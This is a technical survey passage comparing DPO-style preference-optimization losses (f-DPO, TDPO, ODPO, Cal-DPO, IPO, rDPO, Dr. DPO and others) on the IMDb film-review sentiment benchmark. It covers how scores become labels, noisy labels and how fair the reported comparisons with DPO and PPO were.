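Gui and colleagues prefer win rate when people supply only preferences, because preferences give the order of the rewards but not their size. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make a stronger claim, based on two conditions for an evaluation. It must give a higher value to an output that is more likely to win, and it must weight outputs by how often the model produces them. They prove that only win rates satisfy both, if one allows an increasing transformation of each preference probability. Average reward belongs to this family when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, but labels that always favor the higher score do not follow that model. A method given only such labels has no information about whether the researchers will later average probabilities or log-odds.

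But Zhang and Ranganath also prove that a policy can improve on DPO's loss without improving its win rate, and they recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

Average reward accounts for the size of a failure, which can matter. Gui and colleagues accept that win rate is the wrong measure when rewards have an absolute scale, since a narrow win and a large one should then count differently. The sentiment benchmark arguably has such a scale, because the experimenters define the classifier's score as the true reward. Someone who wants a model that never writes a negative review should choose policy A, even though policy B has the higher win rate.

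Whether Best-of-N is optimal also depends on the measure. Earlier theoretical work found it suboptimal for expected reward when the reward model is imperfect. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that it is optimal for win rate if N is well chosen and the reward model usually ranks pairs correctly. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different measures and rest on different assumptions about the reward model's errors.

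A claim that DPO beats PPO on sentiment is therefore incomplete without the measure and the scale of the reward. The DPO paper's frontier used average reward and showed DPO ahead of PPO-GT. Amini and colleagues found the opposite on average reward, with a smaller model and an untuned PPO, so DPO's advantage on that measure does not hold in every setup. Their win-rate result favors DPO, but the PPO in that comparison was trained for a different goal. Neither plot supports a general ranking of the two algorithms.

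Papers from 2026 still report different measures. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) gives win rates against a rival method for its IMDb experiments, while *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* plots an average score, rescaled from −1 to 1. Readers can't convert one into the other without the scores of the individual reviews.

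## Changes to the DPO loss tested on the same task

By 2024, the film-review frontier had become a routine test for new losses, partly because it needs little compute. For one of the methods below, a round of training and evaluation took about 20 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. EXO, which reverses the KL divergence inside the loss, was one of several losses tested this way.

Most of these losses start from m, the margin by which DPO's implicit reward favors the preferred text. The DPO loss is −log σ(m). The variants change how the probability ratios turn into rewards, subtract something from the margin, or add a separate term to the loss.

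### f-DPO: other divergences from the reference model

The RLHF objective penalizes the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Chaoqi Wang and colleagues worked out how DPO changes under other penalties, aiming for more varied output than the mode-seeking reverse KL tends to give. Their method, f-DPO, changes the penalty in the objective and therefore π* itself, whereas EXO changes how the loss measures the distance from the policy to π*.

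Let u be the ratio of a text's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference model's outputs, for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Under such a penalty, the reward of a text becomes

r(x,y) = β f′(u) + a constant for the prefix

and the loss is −log σ( β f′(u_w) − β f′(u_l) ). For the reverse KL, f′(u) is log u plus a constant, which gives ordinary DPO.

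The constant cancels only if f′ is undefined at u = 0. The optimal policy then keeps some probability on every text that the reference model can generate, and no text needs its own correction term. Forward KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average, meet this condition, but total variation and chi-squared do not.

The table shows the reward that each divergence assigns at β = 1, shifted so that an unchanged probability gets zero.

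| Probability relative to reference | Reverse KL (DPO) | Jensen–Shannon | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | −2.30 | −1.70 | −9.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.68 | 0.99 |

Under the forward KL, a preferred text can never gain more than 1, however likely it becomes, while a dispreferred text can lose any amount. The same β therefore has different effects under different divergences. To reach a margin of 3 at β = 0.1, DPO has to separate the log-ratios of the two texts by 30 nats. With the forward KL, cutting the dispreferred text to 1/31 of its original probability is enough, a change of 3.4 nats.

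The optimal policy is also more varied under the forward KL. In the earlier example, where half of the reference model's outputs are positive and the reward is 0 or 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.2 writes 9% negative reviews under the forward KL and less than 1% under the reverse KL.

Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO with GPT-2-large and the siebert classifier, keeping β at 0.1. They compared it with PPO-GT at four penalty coefficients from 0.01 to 0.3. They also built two versions of PPO, one that subtracts the divergence from the reward, as usual, and one that adds it to the loss as a separate term.

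The second version was necessary because some of these penalties vary widely from token to token. If the policy samples a token to which it assigns a tenth of the reference model's probability, the reverse-KL term adds 2.3β to the reward, while the Jensen–Shannon term subtracts 4.3β and the forward-KL term subtracts 23β. PPO's value function has to predict these amounts, which is hard when a few tokens account for most of the total. Moving the penalty into the loss improved PPO for every divergence except the reverse KL.

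f-DPO had a better frontier than both versions of PPO. With the reverse KL, f-DPO is ordinary DPO, so this was also a second comparison of DPO with PPO-GT on the original base model and classifier, and it agrees with the first. It was not fully independent, because the team adapted the official DPO code and thanked Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, for answering questions about the setup. Its PPO came from the trlx library. The paper shows the frontiers only as plots and gives no number of training seeds.

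Wang and colleagues found the lowest entropy with the reverse KL and the highest with the forward KL. They describe a tradeoff between reward and variety, and do not claim that a different divergence earns more reward than DPO. A later table in *Cal-DPO* fits this description, with a reward of 0.615 for f-DPO and 0.617 for DPO on film reviews.

### TDPO: controlling the divergence at each token

DPO compares the probabilities of whole texts. Yongcheng Zeng and colleagues, in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, looked at what happens to the model's predictions along the way. At every position in a training review, they measured the divergence between the reference model's next-token distribution and the policy's, then added up the results:

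SeqKL(x,y) = Σ_t KL( π_ref(·|x,y_<t) ‖ π(·|x,y_<t) )

During DPO training on IMDb, this sum grew much faster on dispreferred reviews than on preferred ones. Zeng and colleagues took this as a sign that DPO controls divergence poorly, and put the difference into the loss:

L_TDPO1 = −log σ(m − δ), with δ = β · SeqKL(x,y_l) − β · SeqKL(x,y_w)

Suppose a pair has a margin of 2 at β = 0.1, and the two sums are 8 nats for the dispreferred review and 5 for the preferred one. Then δ is 0.3, and the pair's weight in the update rises from 0.12 to 0.15. The gradient of the extra term also pulls the policy back toward the reference model along the dispreferred review.

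Along the preferred review, the same gradient has the unwanted effect of pushing the policy away from the reference model. The second version, TDPO2, therefore treats the preferred review's sum as a constant when computing the gradient. It also multiplies δ by a setting α, which makes TDPO2 identical to DPO when α = 0.

TDPO's derivation changes the method's objective by valuing each possible next token at the reward expected if the reference model wrote the rest of the review. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal chance. Their expected rewards are equal, so TDPO's ideal policy does not change their relative probabilities. At β = 0.2, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective makes the second token about six times more likely relative to the first, because it can then favor the ending with a reward of 1.

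With unlimited data and a perfect network, DPO would achieve the highest possible reward at a given KL, and TDPO generally would not. If TDPO does better in practice, it must be because of how it behaves with limited preference pairs and training.

The team tested TDPO with a public GPT-2-large checkpoint already tuned on IMDb and the siebert classifier, evaluating each policy every 100 steps. Both versions of TDPO reached higher rewards than DPO at low divergence, and TDPO2 improved on TDPO1. Large values of α kept the divergence down but made the reward hard to raise, and the team settled on 0.5 for its other experiments.

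The results appear only as curves, without numerical values. DPO ran only at β = 0.1, while TDPO2 ran at several values of α. A different β might have moved DPO's curve, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

*SparsePO*, by Fenia Christopoulou and colleagues (2024), extends the token-level idea by multiplying each token's log-ratio and divergence by a mask value, so that some tokens count heavily while others barely count. Weighting tokens differently makes sense on this task because "wonderful" affects the classifier's score far more than "the" does.

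The frontier in *SparsePO* complicates the earlier ranking by placing TDPO1 at higher reward and larger KL, together with SimPO. SimPO scores texts by their average log-probability per token, without a reference model, so its large divergence from that model is unsurprising. But TDPO1 was supposed to gain reward while staying close to the reference model. Both results can be right, because a method may reach different parts of the plot with different settings, but they show that TDPO1 does not always control divergence better.

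### ODPO: an offset that depends on the scores

DPO treats a narrow preference and an overwhelming one alike. On film reviews this throws information away, because the experimenters know both scores. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put it back by subtracting an offset from the margin:

L_ODPO = −log σ(m − Δ), with Δ = α · log( score(x,y_w) − score(x,y_l) )

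In the main experiment α is 1, and with α = 0 the loss is DPO's. The paper describes the offset as a gap that the policy must exceed, larger for pairs with a stronger preference. The logarithm makes the effect somewhat different. If d is the difference between the scores and α = 1, the loss simplifies to

L_ODPO = log( 1 + d · e^(−m) )

where DPO has log( 1 + e^(−m) ). At the start of training every margin is zero, and a pair's weight in the update is d/(1+d):

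| Score difference d | Offset | Starting weight, ODPO | Starting weight, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.9 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.50 |

On the paper's 0-to-2 scale, a positive and a negative review always differ by at least 1, so their offset is small, between 0 and 0.69. Two reviews of the same polarity differ by at most 0.5, so their offset is always negative, and often strongly so. The main effect is to give less weight to near-ties, which can make up about half of the data.

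Amini and colleagues tested DPO and ODPO with the same 14 values of β, from 0.1 to 5. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb, sampled two continuations per prompt, and scored them with a DistilBERT classifier. After training, they sampled from each model with two random seeds, which gave 28 points per method. ODPO produced all the points on the Pareto front with 5,000 preference pairs, 66% of them with 7,500 pairs, and all of them with 10,000 pairs.

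An appendix gives numbers for β = 0.5 and adds SLiC, an older loss that penalizes the model unless the preferred text scores higher than the other by a fixed margin. Each cell shows the average reward, which is the probability that the text is positive, and the KL divergence in nats.

| Preference pairs | SLiC | DPO | ODPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.71 at 0.55 | 0.72 at 0.39 | 0.76 at 0.35 |
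| 7,500 | 0.81 at 3.56 | 0.83 at 4.13 | 0.87 at 3.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 at 209 | 0.86 at 32.3 | 0.89 at 18.7 |

The 90% confidence intervals for the rewards of DPO and ODPO do not overlap in any row. Those for the KL divergence overlap in every row, so the gain in reward is better established than the reduction in KL. In the main experiment, the two seeds varied only the sampling after training, so results could vary more across retrained models than they did across the paper's repeats.

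All three methods diverged from the reference model far more than the task requires. If half of the reference model's reviews are positive, Best-of-4 produces about 94% positive reviews at no more than 0.64 nats. ODPO reached a reward of 0.89 at 18.7 nats. Doubling its training pairs from 5,000 to 10,000 raised its reward by 0.13 but multiplied its divergence by more than 50. The ranking of the losses therefore compares policies that are all far from the best achievable trade-off between reward and divergence.

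The logarithm seems to help. Using the plain score difference as the offset also beat DPO, but that version needed about 1 nat of divergence to reach a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.4 nats for the logarithmic one. This fits the idea that most of the gain comes from discounting near-ties, which a plain difference can't do because it is never negative. In another test, at β = 0.5 with 7,500 pairs, the highest rewards came at α = 1 and the lowest divergences at smaller values of α.

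Of the methods here, ODPO had the fairest comparison with DPO in terms of tuning. However, ODPO also used the size of the score difference between reviews, while DPO used only which review scored higher. The experiment therefore shows that this extra information is useful and that a very small change to the loss can exploit it. PPO-GT also uses the full score and would have been a natural comparison, but the experiment did not include PPO.

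### Cal-DPO: fixed targets for the implicit rewards

Like Tajwar and colleagues, Teng Xiao and colleagues observed in *Cal-DPO* that DPO can make both texts of a pair less likely, in their case on chat and summarization data. To address this, they give each implicit reward its own target.

Write a_w and a_l for the log-ratios between policy and reference model, without the factor β. The loss for a preference pair is

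L_Cal-DPO = −log σ(a_w − a_l) + ( a_w − 1/(2β) )² + ( a_l + 1/(2β) )²

The first term is DPO's loss with β set to 1. The other two pull the log-ratio of the preferred text toward 1/(2β) and that of the dispreferred text toward −1/(2β). When true rewards r are available, r/β can replace these targets.

When β is small, the targets are too large for a short review to reach. Xiao and colleagues searched over values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 and describe 0.001 as their typical setting. Each target is 5 nats from zero when β is 0.1, and 500 nats when β is 0.001. A review of 48 tokens with a perplexity of 35 has a log-probability of about −171 under the reference model, so even a policy that always wrote this review would have a log-ratio of only about 171.

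The squared terms also overwhelm the first one. At the start of training, the gradient of each squared term with respect to its log-ratio has a magnitude of 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.001, compared with 0.5 for DPO's term. With a small β, the method therefore raises the probability of preferred texts and lowers that of dispreferred ones at a nearly constant rate, whether or not the policy already ranks them correctly. In that respect it resembles the unlikelihood baseline in the DPO paper more than DPO itself, although unlike that baseline it has a point at which it would stop.

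A simple case contradicts Xiao and colleagues' claim that their loss, with the true rewards in the squared terms, is an upper bound on the reverse KL divergence from the policy to π*. Suppose every text has a reward of zero, so that π* equals the reference model, and the policy puts half of its probability on a text that the reference model generates once in a million tries. The reverse KL is then 6.2 nats, while the supposed bound is 1.2. The bound fails because the squared terms are averaged over the reference model's outputs, which almost never include that text.

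None of this rules out a practical benefit, and the paper reports one. These are its averages for film reviews, ranked by reward:

| Method | Reward | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cal-DPO | 0.645 | 32.3 |
| DPOP | 0.632 | 35.6 |
| DPO plus fine-tuning loss | 0.627 | 34.1 |
| PPO | 0.626 | 35.1 |
| DPO | 0.617 | 34.2 |
| f-DPO | 0.615 | 36.4 |
| Supervised model | 0.539 | 35.5 |

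DPOP and the method below it are also designed to stop preferred texts from losing probability. DPOP penalizes the policy when that happens, and the other method adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred text. Cal-DPO scores best on both measures, and the paper says the team tuned every baseline thoroughly.

The supervised and PPO rows in *Cal-DPO*'s table probably come from a 2022 paper by Ramamurthy and colleagues. The supervised model's reward and perplexity match those in that paper, and PPO's reward of 0.626 matches its result for PPO started from a supervised model. The 2022 runs used the smallest GPT-2 and a DistilBERT score between 0 and 1, while *Cal-DPO* describes a policy based on GPT-2-large and a reward equal to the log-odds of a newly trained classifier. Such different setups are very unlikely to agree to three decimal places in both rows. If the rows do come from the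 2022 paper, the table does not compare PPO with DPO under shared conditions and provides little evidence about which is better.

The gaps among the DPO variants are small too. Cal-DPO leads DPOP by 0.013 and DPO by 0.028, and the table includes no measure of variation between runs. In the 2022 experiments, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.012 and 0.023 for comparable settings.

### A loss that a language model proposed

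Researchers derived, or tried to derive, the losses above from an objective. In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Chris Lu and colleagues instead had a language model write candidate losses as code. They trained a model with each loss and gave the evaluation scores back to the language model so that it could propose better ones. They used film reviews to check whether a loss found this way carries over to another task.

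Their best-known result, the log-ratio modulated loss (LRML), blends DPO's loss with an exponential one:

L_LRML = (1 − s) · log( 1 + e^(−m) ) + s · e^(−m), with s = σ(m/0.05)

The loss is almost pure DPO for pairs with a clearly negative margin and almost pure exponential loss for pairs with a clearly positive one. The switch happens within a few tenths of zero and creates a dip in the loss at a margin of about −0.12 and a bump at about 0.07, whereas DPO's loss falls steadily as the margin grows.

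Every pair starts with a margin of zero, between the dip and the bump, where the loss increases with the margin. If the model were trained on one pair alone, the first updates would make the preferred text less likely relative to the other. The margin can then settle in the dip unless updates from other pairs carry it over the bump. The theory of the RLHF objective gives no reason to choose this shape. It might keep the model from fitting every label, or it might be a quirk that did little harm during the search. A reward-KL plot can show whether such a loss works on film reviews, but not which explanation is right.

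### How even the contests were

The experiments differ most in how much freedom they gave DPO.

| Method | Settings of DPO | Settings of the new loss | Repeats | PPO on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-DPO | β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, several divergences | Not given | Yes, PPO-GT |
| TDPO | β = 0.1 | β = 0.1, at least four values of α | Not given | No |
| ODPO | 14 values of β | The same 14 values | Two sampling seeds | No |
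| Cal-DPO | Tuned, range not given | Five values of β | Not given | Yes, but probably from older runs |

An extra setting to tune gives a method an advantage. TDPO2 and ODPO both reduce to DPO when α is zero, and f-DPO does so when its divergence is the reverse KL. If researchers try enough settings and draw the frontier through the best points, these methods should never do worse than DPO, apart from random error. Random error then favors them, as it does any method with more checkpoints to choose from. A narrow win over DPO at one value of β is therefore weak evidence, while ODPO's win over a full range of β values, with α held fixed, is much stronger.

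The new losses have rarely been compared with one another. f-DPO and TDPO have the most similar setups, with the same base model, classifier and β. But apparently, from their descriptions, they started from different fine-tuned models, and TDPO's team compared it with f-DPO only on dialogue. ODPO's rewards come from another classifier, and Cal-DPO's results have no KL axis, so neither can go on the same plot as the first two. Earlier variants looked less impressive when later teams included them. In the Cal-DPO table, f-DPO scored no higher than DPO, and in *SparsePO*, TDPO1's results shifted to larger divergences.

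These papers give good reason to think that DPO's frontier on film reviews can be improved, most clearly by using the size of the score differences. They do not establish which loss improves it most. That would require training every method from the same checkpoint on the same pairs, with a search over β for each method and several runs at each setting.

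## Changing the preference data: label rules, wrong labels and small datasets

ODPO gained reward over DPO mainly by discounting pairs with nearly equal scores. Researchers can also influence training by changing the preference data instead of the loss. With film reviews, they can control how scores become labels, how many labels are wrong and which pairs are labelled.

### How a score becomes a label

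Suppose the classifier gives one continuation a 0.9 probability of being positive and another 0.6. A deterministic labeler, like the one behind the DPO paper's 150,000 pairs, always prefers the first. A labeler that follows the Bradley–Terry model chooses at random, with odds that depend on the scale of the reward. If the rewards are the probabilities themselves, the difference is 0.3 and the labeler prefers the first continuation σ(0.3) ≈ 57% of the time. If the rewards are log-odds, the difference is 1.79 and the labeler prefers the first continuation 86% of the time.

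On the probability scale, two rewards never differ by more than 1, so the most positive review would beat the most negative one only 73% of the time. Experimenters who want clearer labels can multiply the rewards by a constant before sampling. A factor of 10 raises the 57% to 95%. The task doesn't determine the right factor, so two papers that both sample from Bradley–Terry can have labels of very different quality.

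One advantage of random labels over deterministic ones is that how often a continuation wins indicates how much better it is. The derivation of DPO relies on this information, but the film-review experiment in the DPO paper used deterministic labels, which do not contain it.

### The unbounded reward gap and IPO

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that DPO stops keeping the policy close to the reference model when one continuation is always preferred to another. Under Bradley–Terry, a 100% preference requires an infinite difference in reward, and therefore an infinite difference between DPO's log-ratios, whatever the value of β. With unlimited deterministic labels, the optimal DPO policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring continuation of each prefix. Korbak and colleagues derived the same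 collapse for training with no KL penalty.

Sampled labels only partly solve the problem. Most datasets contain each pair once, with one label, and a network that memorizes the pairs can fit each label as if it were certain. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less prone to this problem because its separate reward model usually underfits the preferences, which keeps the learned rewards finite.

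Their remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives the gap a fixed target. With a_w and a_l again standing for the log-ratios of the preferred and dispreferred texts, the loss is

L_IPO = ( a_w − a_l − 1/(2β) )²

At β = 0.1 the target is 5 nats. Beyond it, the loss rises again and pulls the two log-ratios back together. If the labels vary, some pull toward +5 and others toward −5, and the gap settles at (p − 1/2)/β, where p is the chance that the better continuation wins. For the reviews that scored 0.9 and 0.6, compared in isolation, the two losses lead to these gaps at β = 0.1:

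| Label rule | First review wins | Gap under DPO (nats) | Gap under IPO (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on probabilities | 57% | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Bradley–Terry on log-odds | 86% | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Higher score always wins | 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

When the labels are deterministic and plentiful, IPO's optimal policy has the form that Gui and colleagues derived for the highest win rate at a given divergence. At β = 0.1, this policy wins 90% of comparisons with the reference model at a divergence of 1.3 nats. IPO's target is therefore sensible for labels like the DPO paper's, but it maximizes win rate, not the average reward that is usually plotted.

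DPO nevertheless did well on deterministic labels in 2023, probably because training stopped long before any gap became extreme. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks once the policy ranks the pair correctly, so the gap grows ever more slowly. The length of training, and not only β, therefore limits how far the policy moves from the reference model. Plotting reward against the divergence each policy actually reached accounts for this, unlike comparing policies at one value of β or after a fixed number of steps.

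### Flipped labels and robust DPO

In the experiments so far, every label agreed with the classifier. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) studied what happens when a share ε of the labels is wrong. Like the DPO paper, they used GPT-2-large, the siebert classifier and four continuations per prefix. Their prefixes were 20 tokens long. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 12,000 pairs, 10,000 of them for training. They then swapped the preferred and dispreferred texts in each pair with probability 0.4.

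Let L(m) be DPO's loss at margin m, so that L(−m) is the loss the same pair would have with the opposite label. The corrected loss, robust DPO (rDPO), is

L_rDPO = [ (1−ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m) ] / (1−2ε)

With 40% of the labels flipped, this equals 3·L(m) − 2·L(−m). If we take m as the margin in favor of the truly better text, the 60% of pairs with correct labels each contribute 3·L(m) − 2·L(−m), and the 40% with flipped labels each contribute 3·L(−m) − 2·L(m). On average the L(−m) terms cancel, leaving exactly L(m), which is DPO's loss on clean labels.

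An earlier method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the second term where rDPO subtracts it:

L_cDPO = (1−ε) · L(m) + ε · L(−m)

This discourages the policy from trusting any single label too much, but it doesn't undo the effect of the flips.

The correction in rDPO pushes every pair toward its given label harder than DPO does, even when that label is wrong. Because L(−m) = L(m) + m, the corrected loss at ε = 0.4 is L(m) − 2m. Its force on each pair is between 2 and 3, while DPO's never exceeds 1. In a dataset where each pair has one label, these pushes can cancel only across pairs, through features that many reviews share, such as the word "wonderful". A network that memorized individual pairs would do badly, because its loss on a mislabeled pair could fall without limit. The network had little chance to memorize pairs in this experiment, since 1,000 steps of 16 pairs amount to 1.6 passes over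 the data.

The table gives the average classifier probability after training on the flipped labels, with DPO trained on clean labels for comparison. The second column shows the gap between the log-ratios of the better and the worse text that minimizes each loss for a single pair in isolation. This calculation assumes that every method used β = 0.1 and that rDPO and cDPO used the true flip rate. SLiC is the older loss with a fixed margin.

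| Method | Ideal gap (nats) | Reward after 200 steps | Reward after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | No limit | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| rDPO | No limit | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| SLiC | 10.0 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| cDPO | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

rDPO matched training on clean data throughout. Plain DPO coped fairly well at first but was less stable, dropping to 0.72 after 400 steps before it recovered.

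The rewards follow the ideal gaps almost perfectly, which suggests a simple explanation for part of the result. When the better text wins only 60% of the time, DPO learns a small gap between the two texts, so the policy stays closer to the reference model. cDPO shrinks this gap further, while rDPO restores the full strength of the preference. If this explained the whole result, DPO could match rDPO by using a smaller β. Chowdhury and colleagues report rewards without KL divergences, so their tables can't show whether rDPO gets a higher reward at the same KL divergence or only moves further from the reference model.

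After 1,000 steps of DPO, the standard deviation of the scores across reviews is 0.32, almost exactly what it would be if 88% of the reviews scored 1 and the rest 0. About one in eight of the policy's reviews was therefore still clearly negative. For rDPO, the standard deviation rounds to 0.00, so practically every review got the same score. The policy may have learned to write reliably positive reviews, or it may have settled on one enthusiastic text. The learning rate of 0.001 was a thousand times the rate in the EXO experiment on the same base model, which makes a large divergence plausible.

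Chowdhury and colleagues applied the same correction to the reward model in RLHF. After PPO, the average reward was 0.99 with clean labels and 0.78 with flipped labels. With flipped labels, the correction raised the reward to 0.94 and the conservative loss raised it to 0.87. The conservative loss had hurt DPO but helped PPO, so the size of the ideal gap doesn't explain the PPO results.

The researchers prove a bound for a simplified class of policies. To guarantee the same quality, rDPO needs about 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels flipped. The factor is 1.6 when 10% of the labels are wrong and 25 when 40% are wrong. By this estimate, the 10,000 pairs with 40% of their labels flipped were worth about 400 clean pairs. That could well be enough for sentiment, which was easy to learn from few labels in earlier experiments. The bound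 also assumes that the flip rate is known. The researchers set it themselves in the film-review experiment, and they suggest tuning it by cross-validation for human data.

### Dr. DPO: discounting the pairs that do not fit

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, proposed a loss that needs no estimate of the flip rate. They first measured how flipped labels affect ordinary DPO on film reviews, again with GPT-2-large and the siebert classifier. In their plots, the KL divergence and the reward both grew more slowly over one pass through the data when 10% or 30% of the labels were flipped. This fits the explanation that noisy labels make DPO keep the policy closer to the reference model. But when they flipped 40%, lowering β, which lets the policy move further away, did not bring it up to the level of a policy trained on clean labels, so limited movement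 does not explain all the harm from the flips.

Their method, Dr. DPO, replaces the average loss over pairs with

L_DrDPO = −β′ · log( average of σ(m)^(1/β′) )

At the default β′ = 1, this is the negative logarithm of the average probability that the policy's implicit reward assigns to the given labels. DPO instead averages the negative logarithms of the individual probabilities, so a single confident mistake greatly increases the loss. As β′ grows, Dr. DPO approaches DPO.

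In the gradient, each pair gets an extra weight of σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a correct pair whose log-probability is −0.1 and a flipped pair whose log-probability is −1.0. At β′ = 0.1, the weights are about 2 and 0, so the flipped pair has almost no influence. At the default setting, the weights are 1.42 and 0.58, so the flipped pair still has considerable influence.

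The next table compares how strongly each loss pushes a pair's margin toward its label. The cDPO and rDPO columns use ε = 0.4, and the Dr. DPO column assumes β′ = 1 and an average σ(m) of 0.5, its value at the start of training.

| Current margin | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 2.95 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.35 | 2.05 | 0.09 |

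When a label strongly contradicts the policy's ranking of a pair, DPO and rDPO make their largest updates, whereas Dr. DPO gives the pair almost no weight. This is sensible if the label is wrong, but it makes the policy's mistake hard to correct if the label is right. Dr. DPO therefore depends on the policy learning the general pattern before it becomes confident about individual pairs, which it can probably do quickly on film reviews.

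Wu and colleagues' formula selects the most favorable reweighting of the data, because it maximizes the likelihood of the labels. They present the method as distributionally robust optimization, which normally means training against the least favorable reweighting. The most favorable reweighting is more useful when some labels are wrong, since the least favorable one would put the most weight on the wrong labels.

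Dr. DPO got higher and more stable rewards than DPO on film reviews across several values of β, both with no labels flipped and with 40% flipped. The paper shows these results only as curves, and they are open to the same doubt as the rDPO results. If the better text wins 60% of the labels, Dr. DPO at β′ = 1 can always lower its loss by widening the gap further. Like rDPO, it follows the majority of labels entirely and brings back the unlimited gap that Azar and colleagues objected to.

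In the same paper, Wu and colleagues also tested a different kind of bad data. They fine-tuned some reference models partly or wholly on text from an untuned GPT-2-large, so that the starting model was worse. DPO then earned less reward at small divergences, and the two curves met at about 10 nats. With the worst reference model, β = 0.01 did better than β = 0.1, as one would expect when the policy has to change more. However, the divergences were measured from different reference models, so the highest achievable reward at the same KL also differed.

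### Checking an estimate against the truth

Flipping labels tests a method against a known error. When the labeler samples from a known Bradley–Terry model, researchers can also check whether a statistical estimate is correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* does this with film reviews. It estimates the probability that the labeler prefers a trained policy's output to the reference model's, using only labeled pairs of the reference model's outputs.

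There are two obvious ways to do it. One can fit a model ĝ of the labeler, generate text from the policy and let ĝ compare it with the reference texts. This fails if ĝ is wrong. Alternatively, one can reuse the real labels and give each text the weight w = π/π_ref, so that texts the policy would write more often count for more. This fails if π_ref is wrong, for example because a different model generated the data. The doubly robust estimate starts from the first method and uses the second to correct it. For two texts y₁ and y₂ and a label Z, which is 1 if y₁ won and 0 otherwise, the correction is

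½ · ( w(y₁) − w(y₂) ) · ( Z − ĝ(y₁,y₂) )

To illustrate the correction, suppose that half of the reference model's reviews and 88% of the policy's are positive. Positive reviews beat negative ones 73% of the time, and two reviews of the same kind are equally likely to win. The policy's true win rate is then 58.8%. If ĝ always predicts 50%, the first method also gives 50%. The weights are 0.88/0.5 = 1.76 for positive reviews and 0.24 for negative ones. Half of the pairs contain one of each, and in those pairs the labels favor the positive review by 23 percentage points more than ĝ predicts. The average correction is ½ × ½ × 1.52 × 0.231, or 8.8 points, and adding it to 50% gives the true win rate.

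If ĝ is correct, the last factor averages to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the result. Either ĝ or the weights can therefore be wrong, as long as the other is correct.

The team fine-tuned a model from the research group EleutherAI on film reviews and then trained a policy with DPO. They generated and compared many texts and found that the policy's true win rate was 0.681. They then deliberately replaced ĝ with random numbers between 0 and 1, π_ref with the untuned base model, or both, and ran each condition 500 times. The squared error was by far the largest when both were wrong, and it hardly improved beyond 800 pairs. It was much smaller when one was correct, and close to zero at 1,500 pairs when both were correct.

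This clearly confirms the theory. Human labels could not have done so, because their true win rate is unknown. But the errors were crude, since a real preference model is more likely to have a consistent bias, such as favoring long reviews, than to answer at random. The 0.681 also isn't comparable with win rates that count how often a text scores higher, because a random labeler sometimes chooses the worse text.

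*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* then trains policies with the estimator, but only on summarization and dialogue. Its theory bounds how much reward each method can lose. The bound for PPO contains the reward model's error, the bound for DPO contains the reference model's error, and the bound for the new method contains the product of the two. If each error were 10%, the product would be 1%. These are upper limits on the loss, so they don't prove that the new method would have the best frontier on film reviews.

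### Choosing which pairs to label

Labels from a classifier cost almost nothing, but labels from people are expensive, and a simulated labeler can show whether a careful choice of pairs would save money. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, tried this with 5,000 film-review preferences. They represented each text by the features that a fine-tuned GPT-2 computes for it. For each pair, z is the difference between the two feature vectors, and the rule selects the pairs with the largest uncertainty

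b = √( zᵀ V⁻¹ z ), with V = λI + the sum of z zᵀ over the pairs already chosen

Here λ is a small constant and I is the identity matrix. Suppose texts have only two features, λ is 1, and nine chosen pairs differ by one unit in the first feature. V then has the values 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another such pair has an uncertainty of 0.32, while a pair that differs by one unit in the second feature has an uncertainty of 1, so the rule picks the latter.

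In this practical version, V depends only on the texts, so one could work out the whole selection order before collecting any labels. The theoretical version also uses the labels, because it weights each earlier pair by how unpredictable its label was under the current reward estimate. The practical version selects pairs in batches and does not update V within a batch, so a batch can contain several similar pairs.

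The baseline chose pairs at random. Das and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs from each method and tested it on 2,000 other preferences. Active selection gave a more accurate reward model with 5% of the data than random selection did with 40%. If the percentages refer to the full set, that is 250 pairs against 2,000. The team then ran PPO with both kinds of reward model. The policy based on an actively chosen 10% of the data beat the policy based on a random 40% in 60% of comparisons.

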